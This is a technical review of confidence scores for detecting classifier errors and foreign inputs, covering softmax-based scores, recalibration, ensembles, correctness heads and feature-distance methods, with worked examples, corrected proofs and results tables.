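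The margin score compares the top class only with the second most probable one. It ranks B far above A, because B's top class is nine times as probable as any other, while A's top two are almost equal. The MSP, the entropy and the sum of squares all rank A higher. If the probabilities are correct, the prediction for A is right 50% of the time and the prediction for B 45%, so the margin score ranks them in the wrong order. Its ranking would be right if the network had given too much probability to unlikely classes. For example, if each of B's eleven small probabilities should have been 0.01, its top class should have had 0.89. With only two classes, the four scores always rank inputs identically, since each rises with the larger probability.

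The probabilities do not determine the last two scores. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but raises the maximum logit and the energy score by 10. The two scores are related to the MSP by

$$\log \text{MSP} = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy score therefore measures the total evidence for all the classes. Logits of 5, 5 and 1 have an energy score of 5.7, and logits of 4, 0 and 0 have a score of 4.0. The first prediction is split almost evenly between two classes and the second has an MSP of 0.96, yet the first has the higher energy score. This makes the energy score poor at finding errors, but it can help to find foreign inputs, which may give little evidence for any class. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 against six sets of foreign images, and the average FPR95 was 58% for the MSP and 36% for the energy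 score.

For detecting errors, the choice among these scores often matters little. The classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) was right on 92.4% of the images in one sample, with an average MSP of 98.1%. The AUROC for detecting its errors was about 0.92 with the MSP, the entropy or a combination of the two, differing only in the third decimal place. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that more elaborate scores rarely do better than simple ones computed from a single pass through the network.

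### What recalibration can reorder

Recalibration replaces each confidence $s$ with a corrected value $\phi(s)$, using a function $\phi$ fitted to labelled data after training. If $\phi$ is strictly increasing, it keeps the ranking of the inputs, so the detector accepts the same inputs at any fixed coverage. The selective risk at that coverage, the AUROC and the AURC therefore don't change.

The same thing happens whenever software reports one ranking in two units. LIRICAL, a program that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, gives both a likelihood ratio and a probability. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that the probability is a fixed increasing function of the likelihood ratio. Any threshold on one therefore has a matching threshold on the other that accepts exactly the same cases.

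Recalibration matters when the threshold is meant to be a probability of being correct. Suppose a hospital wants to accept a prediction only if its chance of error is below 20%, so it sets the threshold at 0.80. If the network is overconfident, the hospital accepts too many images. Correcting the confidences makes the same threshold accept fewer. But the hospital could have got the same result by raising the threshold, so recalibration helps it choose a point on the risk-coverage curve without improving the curve.

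*Temperature scaling*, the most common method of recalibration, divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax. Engineers choose $T$ on labelled validation data. A value above 1 lowers the confidences, which suits an overconfident network, and the predicted labels stay the same for any $T$. The margin score becomes

$$\frac{z_{(1)}}{T} - \frac{z_{(2)}}{T} = \frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{T}$$

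so every input's margin shrinks or grows by the same factor, and the ranking cannot change. The same is true of the maximum logit.

The MSP is different. Let $\Delta_j$ be the distance from the largest logit down to the logit of class $j$. Then

$$\text{MSP}_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all classes except the predicted one. With two classes there is one term, and the order is again fixed. With more classes, the terms change at different rates. For prediction B the sum consists of eleven small terms, which shrink quickly as $T$ falls. For A it consists mainly of one large term, which shrinks slowly. At $T = 1$, A has the higher confidence, but at $T = 0.9$ A has 0.508 and B has 0.511. As $T$ approaches zero, only the closest rival matters, and the MSP ranks inputs as the margin score does. As $T$ grows very large, it ranks them by the largest logit minus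 the average logit.

Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which two three-class predictions swap places in the confidence ranking between $T = 1$ and $T = 3$. They argue that swaps must be rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This does not follow, because the inputs stay reversed beyond the crossing point, as A and B do at every temperature below about 0.9. How many pairs swap depends on the network and has to be measured.

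Some recalibration methods are not strictly increasing. *Histogram binning* groups predictions into a few bins by confidence and gives every prediction in a bin the same score, the fraction of that bin's predictions that were right. Consider the 420 sharp and 280 tilted X-rays from the earlier example, with error rates of 4.8% and 14.3%. If binning puts them all in one bin, each gets a confidence of 0.914, which is perfectly calibrated by score level because 640 of the 700 predictions are right. But a hospital that wants to accept only 420 predictions then has to pick them at random, and about 8.6% of them will be wrong. Before binning, it could have accepted only the sharp images, with an error rate of 4.8%.

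*Isotonic regression*, which fits the best non-decreasing function to the data, has a milder form of this flaw. Wherever the observed accuracies are out of order, it merges neighbouring confidences into a single value. Rabanser and Papernot list both binning and isotonic regression as preserving the order of the scores, which is true only if ties are ignored. For selective classification, they advise against binning and *vector scaling*, which rescales each class's logit separately, because Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) found that both consistently lowered the AUROC. This reverses the advice in Rabanser's earlier doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which has a chapter based on the same research and recommended binning and vector scaling as ways to improve the ranking.

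Ties can arise without binning, for example when a language model prompted for its confidence in a label outputs only round numbers such as 80% or 90%. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun et al., 2026) treats a score's resolution, along with its ranking quality, as one of the properties that determine whether the score is usable in practice.

### Five sources of loss

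Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a selective classifier falls short of the oracle that accepts every right prediction before any wrong one. At each coverage $c$, the *gap* $\Delta(c)$ is the oracle's accuracy on the inputs it accepts minus the classifier's. They attribute it to five sources:

- Noise in the labels, which causes even the best classifier to make mistakes.
- A model too limited to learn the best classification rule.
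- A score that ranks inputs in the wrong order. The *ranking loss* is how much lower this makes the average $\eta$ of the accepted inputs.
- Random variation in a finite test set, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of its size.
- Practical problems, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift.

The paper's Theorem 1 states that, apart from the last two sources, the gap is at most the sum of the first three. The theorem is false as printed. For two classes, 0 and 1, let $q(x)$ be the true probability of class 1. The paper measures the second source by the average of $|\eta(x) - q(x)|$ over the accepted inputs. Suppose $q$ is 0.1 everywhere and a classifier always predicts 1. Its $\eta$ is also 0.1, so the second term is zero. The noise term is 0.1, and the ranking loss is zero because all inputs are alike, so the bound is 0.1. But at 10% coverage the oracle is always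 right and the classifier is right 10% of the time, so the actual gap is 0.9. For a classifier that always predicts 0, which is the best possible choice here, the second term is 0.8.

Replacing this term with regret, the amount by which the classifier's chance of error exceeds that of the best classifier, repairs the theorem. In the example the regret is 0.8, and 0.1 + 0.8 equals the true gap of 0.9. The repaired bound always holds because the gap cannot exceed the error rate among accepted predictions, which is the sum of noise and regret. The bound is loose because a bad ranking already raises that error rate, and the bound then counts the ranking loss again.

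An exact split is possible. Let $\overline{\text{acc}}(c)$ be the oracle's accuracy and $A_c^*$ the inputs that the best score accepts. Then

$$\Delta(c) = \Big(\overline{\text{acc}}(c) - \mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid X \in A_c^*]\Big) + \text{ranking loss}(c)$$

No score computed from the input can reduce the first part of the gap. In the earlier example of patients standing up and patients in bed, the gap at 50% coverage is 0.20, of which the first part is 0.05 and the ranking loss is 0.15.

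To see which methods reduce the gap, Rabanser and Papernot trained networks of three sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared the plain MSP with temperature scaling; *self-adaptive training*, which changes the labels of uncertain training images during training and adds an extra class for abstaining; and a *deep ensemble*, which averages the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting weights. Rabanser's thesis gives these numbers for the gap, averaged over all levels of coverage, with the ECE after the slash. Lower is better for both.

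| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error and about 1% of the gap. Self-adaptive training left most of the calibration error but reduced the gap more. Ensembles had the smallest gap at every size, but replacing the small network with ResNet-18 reduced the gap by 0.053, more than twice as much as any change of method.

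The table doesn't establish Rabanser and Papernot's conclusion that ensembles and self-adaptive training help because they reorder the predictions. Both methods change the classifier as well as the score, and a classifier that makes fewer errors tends to have a smaller gap even if its ranking is no better. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the sources of loss they identify are hard to separate for methods that change training. Temperature scaling is the only alternative in the table that doesn't change the predicted labels, so its result is the easiest to attribute to the score.

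The same difficulty affects their results for corrupted images and for the Camelyon17 slides. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 0.004 for clean test images and 0.106 for images with the most severe of five levels of corruption, such as noise, blur or fog. Abstaining when confidence is low therefore loses much of its value on degraded images, but it is unclear from these results how much of that loss a better score could recover, because corruption also makes the classifier less accurate and can make its errors harder to predict.

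### Two results on calibration that seem to conflict

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting errors. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) studied 523 ready-made ImageNet classifiers and, as Rabanser and Papernot report, found that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction.

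Most of the conflict arises because the groups tested different methods. Zhu and colleagues mainly tested methods that change how a network learns. *Mixup* trains it on blends of two images with blended labels, and *label smoothing* moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others. With a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, mixup reduced the ECE from 4.1% to 3.0% but also lowered the AUROC for detecting errors.

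| Training method | AUROC | AURC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.8% | 0.0099 | 45.0% |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 0.0151 | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | 81.9% | 0.0245 | 44.8% |
| Focal loss | 90.7% | 0.0107 | 45.9% |

Judging from the AURC figures, the networks trained with mixup and label smoothing had about the same error rate as the standard one, around 6%, so a difference in accuracy doesn't explain the result. Zhu and colleagues found that both methods lowered the confidence of correct predictions. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy, but it also makes the confidence scores of right and wrong predictions overlap more. *Focal loss*, which gives less weight to training images that the network already classifies confidently, reduced the ECE to 1.6% and hardly changed the AUROC, so better calibration doesn't always make the ranking worse.

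The harm also depends on the threshold. FPR95 is measured at the threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions, where label smoothing made almost no difference and mixup helped. A hospital that rejects very few predictions might not notice the harm, but one that accepts only the most confident predictions would. The effects were milder on CIFAR-100, where mixup even gave a slightly lower AURC than standard training with three of the four kinds of network.

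The studies differ much less on temperature scaling itself. Zhu and colleagues found a slightly negative effect when they chose $T$ on validation data and a negligible gain when they chose the best $T$ on the test set. Rabanser and Papernot found changes of at most 0.001 in the gap on CIFAR-100. The MSP formula allows a small effect in either direction, because $T$ changes how much the less probable classes count. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers have a thousand classes, which may allow more reordering of inputs than the ten in CIFAR-10.

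So neither result supports a general claim about calibration. A method that changes training can make the ranking better or worse. A strictly increasing correction cannot change the ranking, and temperature scaling usually changes it little. In all of these cases, a low ECE is no evidence of a good ranking. *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of calibration methods, therefore measures both the reduction in calibration error and any damage to the original model's predictive performance.

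Zhu and colleagues propose a different kind of training, which looks for *flat minima*, settings of the network's weights at which small changes barely affect the loss. They reason that a correct prediction with a comfortable margin should stay correct after such changes. Combining two such techniques improved both error detection and calibration in their experiments. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) extends the comparison to methods designed for OOD detection, many of which also made errors harder to detect.

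### Repairing a ranking with the logits alone

Galil and colleagues found that networks differ widely in how well their confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. One vision transformer could reach 99% accuracy on ImageNet by classifying only the 47% of images on which it was most confident. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 99% however few images it classified, because some of its most confident predictions were wrong. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) shows how to repair some poor rankings without retraining the network.

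They subtract the average logit $\mu$ from each logit and divide by the length of the resulting vector:

$$z' = \frac{z - \mu}{\tau\,\lVert z - \mu \rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_p = \big(|v_1|^p + \dots + |v_K|^p\big)^{1/p}$$

A score such as the MSP or the maximum logit then uses $z'$ instead of $z$. The temperature $\tau$ is fixed, but the length varies between inputs, so each input in effect gets its own temperature. This can change how every score in the table ranks the inputs, including the margin score.

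For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give an MSP of 0.84, and doubling them to 8, 4 and 2 raises it to 0.98. With $p = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, the largest normalised logit is 0.77 in both cases, so the detector gives both predictions the same score. This is an improvement if the network tends to produce long logit vectors whether or not it is right, and Cattelan and Silva build on earlier work linking long logit vectors to overconfidence. If length does indicate correctness, normalising discards useful information.

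Users therefore have to choose $p$ using labelled data. *One Score, Two Decisions* notes that the method offers no way to tell in advance which network needs the repair. The method is practical even for users who see only the softmax probabilities, because the logarithms of these differ from the logits by a constant, and subtracting the average removes it.

*One Score, Two Decisions* also shows how much a divisor that varies between inputs can matter. It compares a search score summed over the query's words with the same sum divided by the query's length. The two versions always put the same candidate first. Replacing the top score with the margin between the top two candidates raised the AUROC by 0.178 for the sum and 0.077 for the average.

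### Ensembles and learned correctness heads

Every score so far depends only on the logits, so two images with the same logits get the same score. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) explains that such scores cannot detect any difference in features that the final layer ignores.

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. Suppose one network gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.80 on each of two X-rays. Four more networks give the first image 0.82, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.79, and the second 0.60, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.30. The averages are 0.80 and 0.50. The first network's high confidence on the second image depended on its random start, and averaging reduces that effect. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training and five times the computation for each prediction. Rabanser's thesis avoids the repeated training by comparing one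 network's predictions at several stages of a single training run.

The second model in the multicalibration check, which predicts whether the classifier is right, can also supply the confidence score. Such a model is called a *correctness head*, and it is usually small and takes the network's features as input. ConfidNet, for example, learns from the mistakes the network makes on the images it was trained on. Zhu and colleagues point out that a network with very high training accuracy makes few or no such mistakes. Setting aside labelled images for the head gives it more mistakes to learn from, but they are still scarce. A network that is 95% accurate makes only about 100 mistakes on 2,000 images.

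Other designs train the classifier and its selection head together. *Towards Better Selective Classification* finds that their advantage comes from a better classifier rather than the head, and that selecting by the classifier's own scores works better than using the head. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes the resulting practice of training with a selection head, then discarding it and using the MSP. A head is therefore only worth keeping if it ranks the same classifier's predictions better than the MSP does.

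A correctness head can also measure how much the ranking could improve. Let $D$ be the amount by which the best possible head reduces the average squared error in predicting correctness, compared with the classifier's confidence $s$. Since the best head predicts $\eta(x)$,

$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[(s(X) - \eta(X))^2\big]$$

Rabanser and Papernot use a theorem by Gollakota and colleagues (2025) to quantify the link with multicalibration. The more a head from some family of models can improve on the confidence, the larger the violation of multicalibration over groups of inputs that related models can define.

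They then state that the ranking loss is at most $\sqrt{2D}$ at every coverage. Their proof drops a factor of $1/c$, and the result fails at low coverage. Suppose the network is always right on 2% of images and right half the time on the rest, and gives all of them a confidence of 0.51. Then $D$ is 0.0049 and the stated limit is 0.10. But at a coverage of 2% the best score is always right and the network's confidence is right 51% of the time, so the ranking loss is 0.49. A correct limit is

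$$\text{ranking loss}(c) \le \sqrt{\frac{2D}{c}}$$

which gives 0.70 here. To derive it, compare the inputs that the detector accepts with those that the best score would accept. The detector has already taken the inputs with the highest $s$, so the best score can only gain where $\eta$ differs from $s$. The inputs on which the two disagree make up at most $2c$ of the total, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives the limit. A small $D$ therefore guarantees a good ranking at high coverage, but much less for a hospital that accepts only a few predictions.

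Rabanser and Papernot ran the test on ResNet-18 networks, training a small head on a held-out fifth of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the head's advantage barely grew during training for any method. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably for the MSP, with or without temperature scaling, but not for self-adaptive training or ensembles. On a dataset of 196 car models, the head's advantage was small only for the ensemble.

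These results fit the view that ensembles rank predictions better, but they are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. The curves show the change in the head's advantage since the first round of training, so a flat curve does not mean the advantage is zero. The head can also improve the squared error by correcting confidences that are uniformly too high, without changing how the inputs are ranked. A fairer test would recalibrate the confidence first and then compare the AUROCs of the head and the MSP on the same predictions.

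## Distances in feature space

A knee X-ray may produce the same logits as a chest X-ray even though its features are far from those of any training image. Scores based on distances between features can separate the two without retraining the classifier.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the *Mahalanobis score*. They average the training features of each class $c$ to get a mean $\mu_c$. They also compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, from the deviations of training images from their own class mean. For a new image with features $z$, the squared distance to class $c$ is

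$$D_c^2(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

and the score is minus the smallest of these distances. The inverse covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where training features vary little. If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, the log density of class $c$ at $z$ is a constant minus $D_c^2/2$, so the score ranks images by their density under the nearest class.

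Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes. The features average (0, 0) for healthy images and (6, 0) for pneumonia images. Within each class, the variance is 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. The network predicts the class with the nearer mean. The last column gives $\eta$ if the features are exactly Gaussian.

| Image | Features | $D^2$ to healthy | $D^2$ to pneumonia | Score | $\eta$ |
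|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.82 |
| B | (0, 2) | 16 | 25 | −16 | 0.99 |
| C | (3, 0) | 2.25 | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0.50 |

A and B are equally far from the healthy mean in ordinary distance, but B gets a much lower score because healthy images hardly vary vertically.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian assumption. They store the features of the training images and use minus the distance $r_k$ from the new image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius $r_k$ around the new image contains $k$ of the $n$ stored points, so the density there is roughly

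$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{n\,V_d\,r_k^{\,d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $V_d$ the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is $\pi$ in two dimensions. With 400 training images and $k=4$, the fourth neighbour of A is typically about 0.23 away. This gives a density of 0.060, close to the true 0.059. For C the distance is about 0.25, and for B it is more than 1.

Both scores therefore rank A first, C second and B last, which is a poor order for detecting errors. C lies halfway between the classes, so its label is equally likely to be right or wrong, while B's label is almost certainly right if the Gaussian model still holds that far out. The two scores measure only the density of an input, which cancels out of the best test for errors.

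Ranking inputs by neighbour distance makes more sense for OOD detection. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on this distance matches the best rule under their density estimate if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the region where training features are rare. Real OOD images are unlikely to be spread so evenly.

The methods also differ in what they store. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between the compact Mahalanobis summary, which assumes a shape for the data, and neighbour methods, which assume no shape but keep the training features. The paper's method records the range of each monitored value within clusters of training images, then counts how many of a new image's values fall outside those ranges. Neighbour methods can need little storage, though. On ImageNet, Sun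 and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 54.7% with all the training images and 54.3% with a random 1% of them.

### Better distances

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the length of the feature vector varies much more in many networks than the Gaussian model predicts. In one of these networks, the vision transformer SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors got high scores whether or not they were foreign. Images of a single colour often produce short vectors, so the detector accepted some inputs that should have been easy to reject.

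Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. This lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a set of images chosen to contain no objects from ImageNet's classes. Nearest-neighbour distances also need this normalisation, which Sun and colleagues report lowered the FPR95 of their nearest-neighbour method by 61 percentage points.

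*Relative Mahalanobis distance* addresses a different problem. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, took a network trained on CIFAR-100 and gave it images from CIFAR-10. The foreign images stood out only in the 120 directions in which the features varied most. The many other directions added similar amounts to every image's distance and obscured the difference. Ren and colleagues therefore fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring class, and subtract the distance $D_0^2$ to it:

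$$\min_c D_c^2(z) - D_0^2(z)$$

The score is a log likelihood ratio between the nearest class and a general background, which stands in for the unknown distribution of foreign inputs. Directions that do not distinguish the classes nearly cancel in this ratio. Using it instead of the plain distance raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%, just above the MSP's 80.1%. With a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, however, the plain distance did slightly better, at 94.4% against 93.1%.

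Another refinement, *ViM*, measures the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. It converts the length of that part into a logit for an imaginary "foreign" class and applies softmax to all the logits together. Müller and Hein compared these methods on 44 ImageNet classifiers, with five sets of foreign images:

| Score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% |
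| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised features | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 34.9% |

Nearest-neighbour methods had no advantage over a Gaussian model fitted to well-prepared features, even though they make no assumption about the shape of the data. Normalisation does not always help: for one transformer whose features already fitted the Gaussian model, it raised the FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3%.

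*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) is the strongest recent refinement of the Mahalanobis score. Kim and Yoon observed that an in-distribution image is usually close to one class mean and far from the others, while a foreign image tends to be moderately far from every mean. The distances of an in-distribution image therefore vary more between classes, and they add a multiple of this variance to the normalised Mahalanobis score. Averaged over three ImageNet networks, this lowered FPR95 from 47.4% for the normalised score to 44.7%, compared with 62.9% for the original Mahalanobis score. They tuned the multiple on foreign images from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the five test sets, but the gains were larger on three of the other four sets than on OpenImage-O.

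No score was best on every dataset and network. Neighbours had a higher AUROC than MahaVar on CIFAR-10, 91.8% against 91.1%. SCALE, a method that rescales features, did better than MahaVar on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but its AUROC fell to 64% and 69% on the two transformers. This drop fits the view in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) that methods based on feature distances are more stable across architectures.

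All of these methods still perform poorly on near-OOD inputs. MahaVar's FPR95 was 16% on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, but 76% on SSB-Hard, whose classes closely resemble those in ImageNet. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) attributes this weakness to near-OOD inputs activating much the same features as familiar inputs.

### From distances to likelihood ratios

Heng and Soh turn both distances into scores for detecting errors. They run the classifier on labelled training images and separate the features of the images it labels correctly from those of the images it mislabels. A prediction for a new image is more trustworthy if the image's features are close to the first group and far from the second.

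The Mahalanobis version computes class means and a shared covariance within each group. Its score is $D_{\text{wrong}}^2 - D_{\text{correct}}^2$, where $D_{\text{wrong}}^2$ and $D_{\text{correct}}^2$ are the squared distances to the nearest class mean in the wrong and correct groups. If each group follows a single Gaussian, this score equals twice the log likelihood ratio plus a constant that depends on the two covariances, so it gives the best possible ranking.

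The neighbour version starts from the density estimate. Let $N_c$ and $N_w$ be the numbers of correctly and wrongly labelled training images, and $u$ and $v$ the distances from $z$ to its $k$-th neighbour in each group. Then

$$\hat p_{\text{correct}}(z) = \frac{k}{N_c V_d\,u^d}, \qquad \hat p_{\text{wrong}}(z) = \frac{k}{N_w V_d\,v^d}$$

Dividing removes $k$ and $V_d$, and taking logarithms gives

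$$\log\frac{\hat p_{\text{correct}}(z)}{\hat p_{\text{wrong}}(z)} = d\,(\log v - \log u) + \log\frac{N_w}{N_c}$$

The last term is the same for every input and $d$ is a positive constant, so the difference in log distances, $\log v - \log u$, ranks inputs in the same order as the estimated likelihood ratio.

The same equation gives an estimate of $\eta$. If the training images have the same accuracy $a$ as new ones, $N_w/N_c$ equals the factor $(1-a)/a$ that links the likelihood ratio to the odds of a correct label. The two cancel, leaving

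$$\frac{\hat\eta(z)}{1-\hat\eta(z)} = \left(\frac{v}{u}\right)^d$$

In the two-feature example, the network misclassifies about 27 of its 400 training images. Typical distances for image A are $u = 0.26$ and $v = 0.54$. The estimated odds are $(0.54/0.26)^2 = 4.3$, so $\hat\eta$ is 0.81, close to the true 0.82. For C the distances are about equal and $\hat\eta$ is 0.5, so the score now ranks A above C for the right reason.

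In practice, Heng and Soh average the log distances to the nearest $k$ points in each group. When $k$ is large and all $k$ points are close, the average differs from the log distance to the $k$-th point by about $1/d$. This difference is the same in both groups, so it cancels.

### Whether the assumptions hold

Heng and Soh support the Gaussian assumption with an argument from Lee and colleagues. If the features of each class are Gaussian with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But softmax probabilities do not imply Gaussian features, because multiplying the density of every class at $z$ by the same function of $z$ leaves the class probabilities unchanged and can make the features far from Gaussian. In real networks, Sun and colleagues found that the features they tested failed a standard test of normality, and Müller and Hein found heavy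 tails in some networks but not others.

The assumption for the ratio would fail even if the classes were exactly Gaussian. The features determine the predicted label, so the pneumonia images that the network labels correctly all lie on one side of its decision boundary, and those it mislabels lie on the other. If the class is Gaussian, each of these groups follows a Gaussian cut off at the boundary, which is not itself Gaussian. The fit may still be good enough to rank inputs, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

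The theorem also treats each group as one Gaussian, while the score takes the nearest of many class means. With several classes, a group's density is a *mixture*, a weighted sum of one Gaussian per class. Taking the nearest mean keeps only the largest term. With $K$ equally weighted classes, this can change the log density of either group by up to $\log K$, or 6.9 for a thousand classes. The error is largest where classes overlap, which is also where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

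In the two-feature example, let D be an image at (2.5, 0), where $\eta$ is 0.68. With unlimited training data, the Mahalanobis ratio gives D a score of −2.26 and C, whose $\eta$ is 0.50, a score of −2.19, so C ranks higher even though its prediction is less reliable. Using the full sum instead of the nearest mean corrects the order by raising D's score to −2.08 and leaving C's at −2.19.

Both versions learn from mistakes on training data, which can be as scarce as they are for a correctness head. A network that Ren and colleagues trained on bacterial DNA mislabelled 0.04% of the training examples but 14% of the test data. Heng and Soh also group the mistakes by true class. If a network mislabels some pneumonia images as healthy and others as fluid, the mean of these mistakes may fall in a region that contains neither kind.

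The neighbour version does not assume that each group has a particular shape, but its proof requires $k$ to grow without limit while the fraction of the group it represents shrinks to zero. Heng and Soh use $k = 25$. Sun and colleagues found that the best $k$ fell from 1,000 to 10 when they kept only 1% of the training images, which suggests that setting $k$ to a fixed fraction of the training set works best in practice.

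The larger difficulty is the number of dimensions. The estimate assumes that the density is nearly constant within the ball around the new image. Suppose the training features evenly fill a large ball, and a smaller ball must contain one in every 10,000 of them. The smaller ball's radius is 1% of the large ball's in two dimensions but 99% in 1,000 dimensions, so even the nearest neighbours are far away. Real features may vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, which would make the neighbours closer. But if the number of directions varies across the space, $d$ is no longer constant and the score can rank inputs wrongly. For example, a distance ratio of 1.5 means odds of 2.3 in two dimensions, while a smaller ratio of 1.3 means odds of 3.7 in five.

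### Adding two scores

Heng and Soh get their best results by adding a multiple $\lambda$ of the margin score or the MSP to one of the ratio scores. Suppose the two scores are the logarithms of likelihood ratios $L_1$ and $L_2$. Then

$$\log L_1 + \lambda \log L_2 = \log\big(L_1 L_2^{\lambda}\big)$$

The sum is optimal if, for both correctly labelled and mislabelled inputs, the true density is proportional to the product of the densities behind the two scores, with the second raised to the power $\lambda$. This condition holds with $\lambda = 1$, for example, when the two pieces of evidence are independent among correct predictions and also among wrong ones.

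Suppose each of two measurements on an image has a value that is four times as common among right predictions as among wrong ones. The combined ratio is 16 if the measurements are independent, but only 4 if the second repeats the first. A second image with ratios of 9 and 1 has a combined ratio of 9 when the second measurement adds nothing. Adding the logarithms of the ratios always ranks the first image higher, but the second should rank higher if the first image's measurements repeat each other. Some repetition is likely because the logits and the distances are computed from the same features.

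The proof has another gap. Heng and Soh replace each score by its logarithmic form "without loss of generality" because this preserves the ranking by that score alone, but it can change the ranking by the sum. For example, two predictions with scores of (1, 3) and (2.5, 1) have sums of 4 and 3.5. Taking the logarithm of the second score changes the sums to 2.1 and 2.5, which reverses the order.

The choice of $\lambda$ is therefore empirical. Heng and Soh choose it so that neither score overwhelms the other, and their values range from 0.05 to 10,000. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) adds a neighbour score to a Gaussian log density without weights, to avoid an arbitrary choice. Its formula still includes an arbitrary weight, because it multiplies the log distance by the square root of the number of features, whereas the density estimate would use the number itself. However,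 it computes the two scores from different features, which makes it more plausible that they are independent. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the combined score had an AUROC of 91.1% on near-OOD images, compared with 90.6% for a neighbour score alone.

### Results on images and reviews

Heng and Soh tested their scores on three image classifiers. CLIP matches an image to written descriptions of the classes, while EVA and ResNet-50 were trained on ImageNet labels. They used ImageNet and six shifted sets, including sketches, artistic renditions and heavily corrupted photographs, and mixed each shifted set with ordinary ImageNet images. Four of the seven sets cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Heng and Soh also trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify Amazon reviews. The table gives the AURC in hundredths, and lower is better.

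| Score | CLIP, all 7 sets | CLIP, 4 sets | EVA, 4 sets | ResNet-50, 4 sets | Amazon, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 8.43 | 11.5 | 5.43 | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| Margin | 5.67 | 7.39 | 4.11 | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 11.3 | 13.9 | 5.60 | 39.9 | 22.2 |
| Neighbours | 9.83 | 13.1 | 5.56 | 36.4 | 21.3 |
| Mahalanobis ratio | 6.50 | 7.81 | 4.18 | 21.1 | 14.4 |
| Neighbour ratio | 5.89 | 7.32 | 4.31 | 25.3 | 14.2 |
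| Mahalanobis ratio + margin | 5.12 | 6.51 | 3.86 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| Neighbour ratio + margin | 5.01 | 6.43 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 13.8 |

The ratio versions beat the plain distances in every column. On CLIP, the AURC fell by about 40% and its normalised form by about half. This doesn't establish Heng and Soh's conclusion that their theoretical assumptions hold well in practice. Unlike the plain distances, the ratio scores use information about which training images the classifier got wrong, which could help even if the density estimates were poor. The ratio scores are in effect simple correctness heads, so a comparison with an ordinary head trained on the same labels would be more informative.

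The margin alone is a much stronger baseline. On average, it beat both ratio scores for EVA, for ResNet-50, and for CLIP on all seven sets. Adding a ratio score to the margin still helped, and the best combination lowered the AURC by 12% for CLIP on all sets, 6% for EVA and about 2% for ResNet-50. The tables have no error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise. On sketches, ResNet-50's plain MSP beat every combination (23.4 against 24.1 for the best one).

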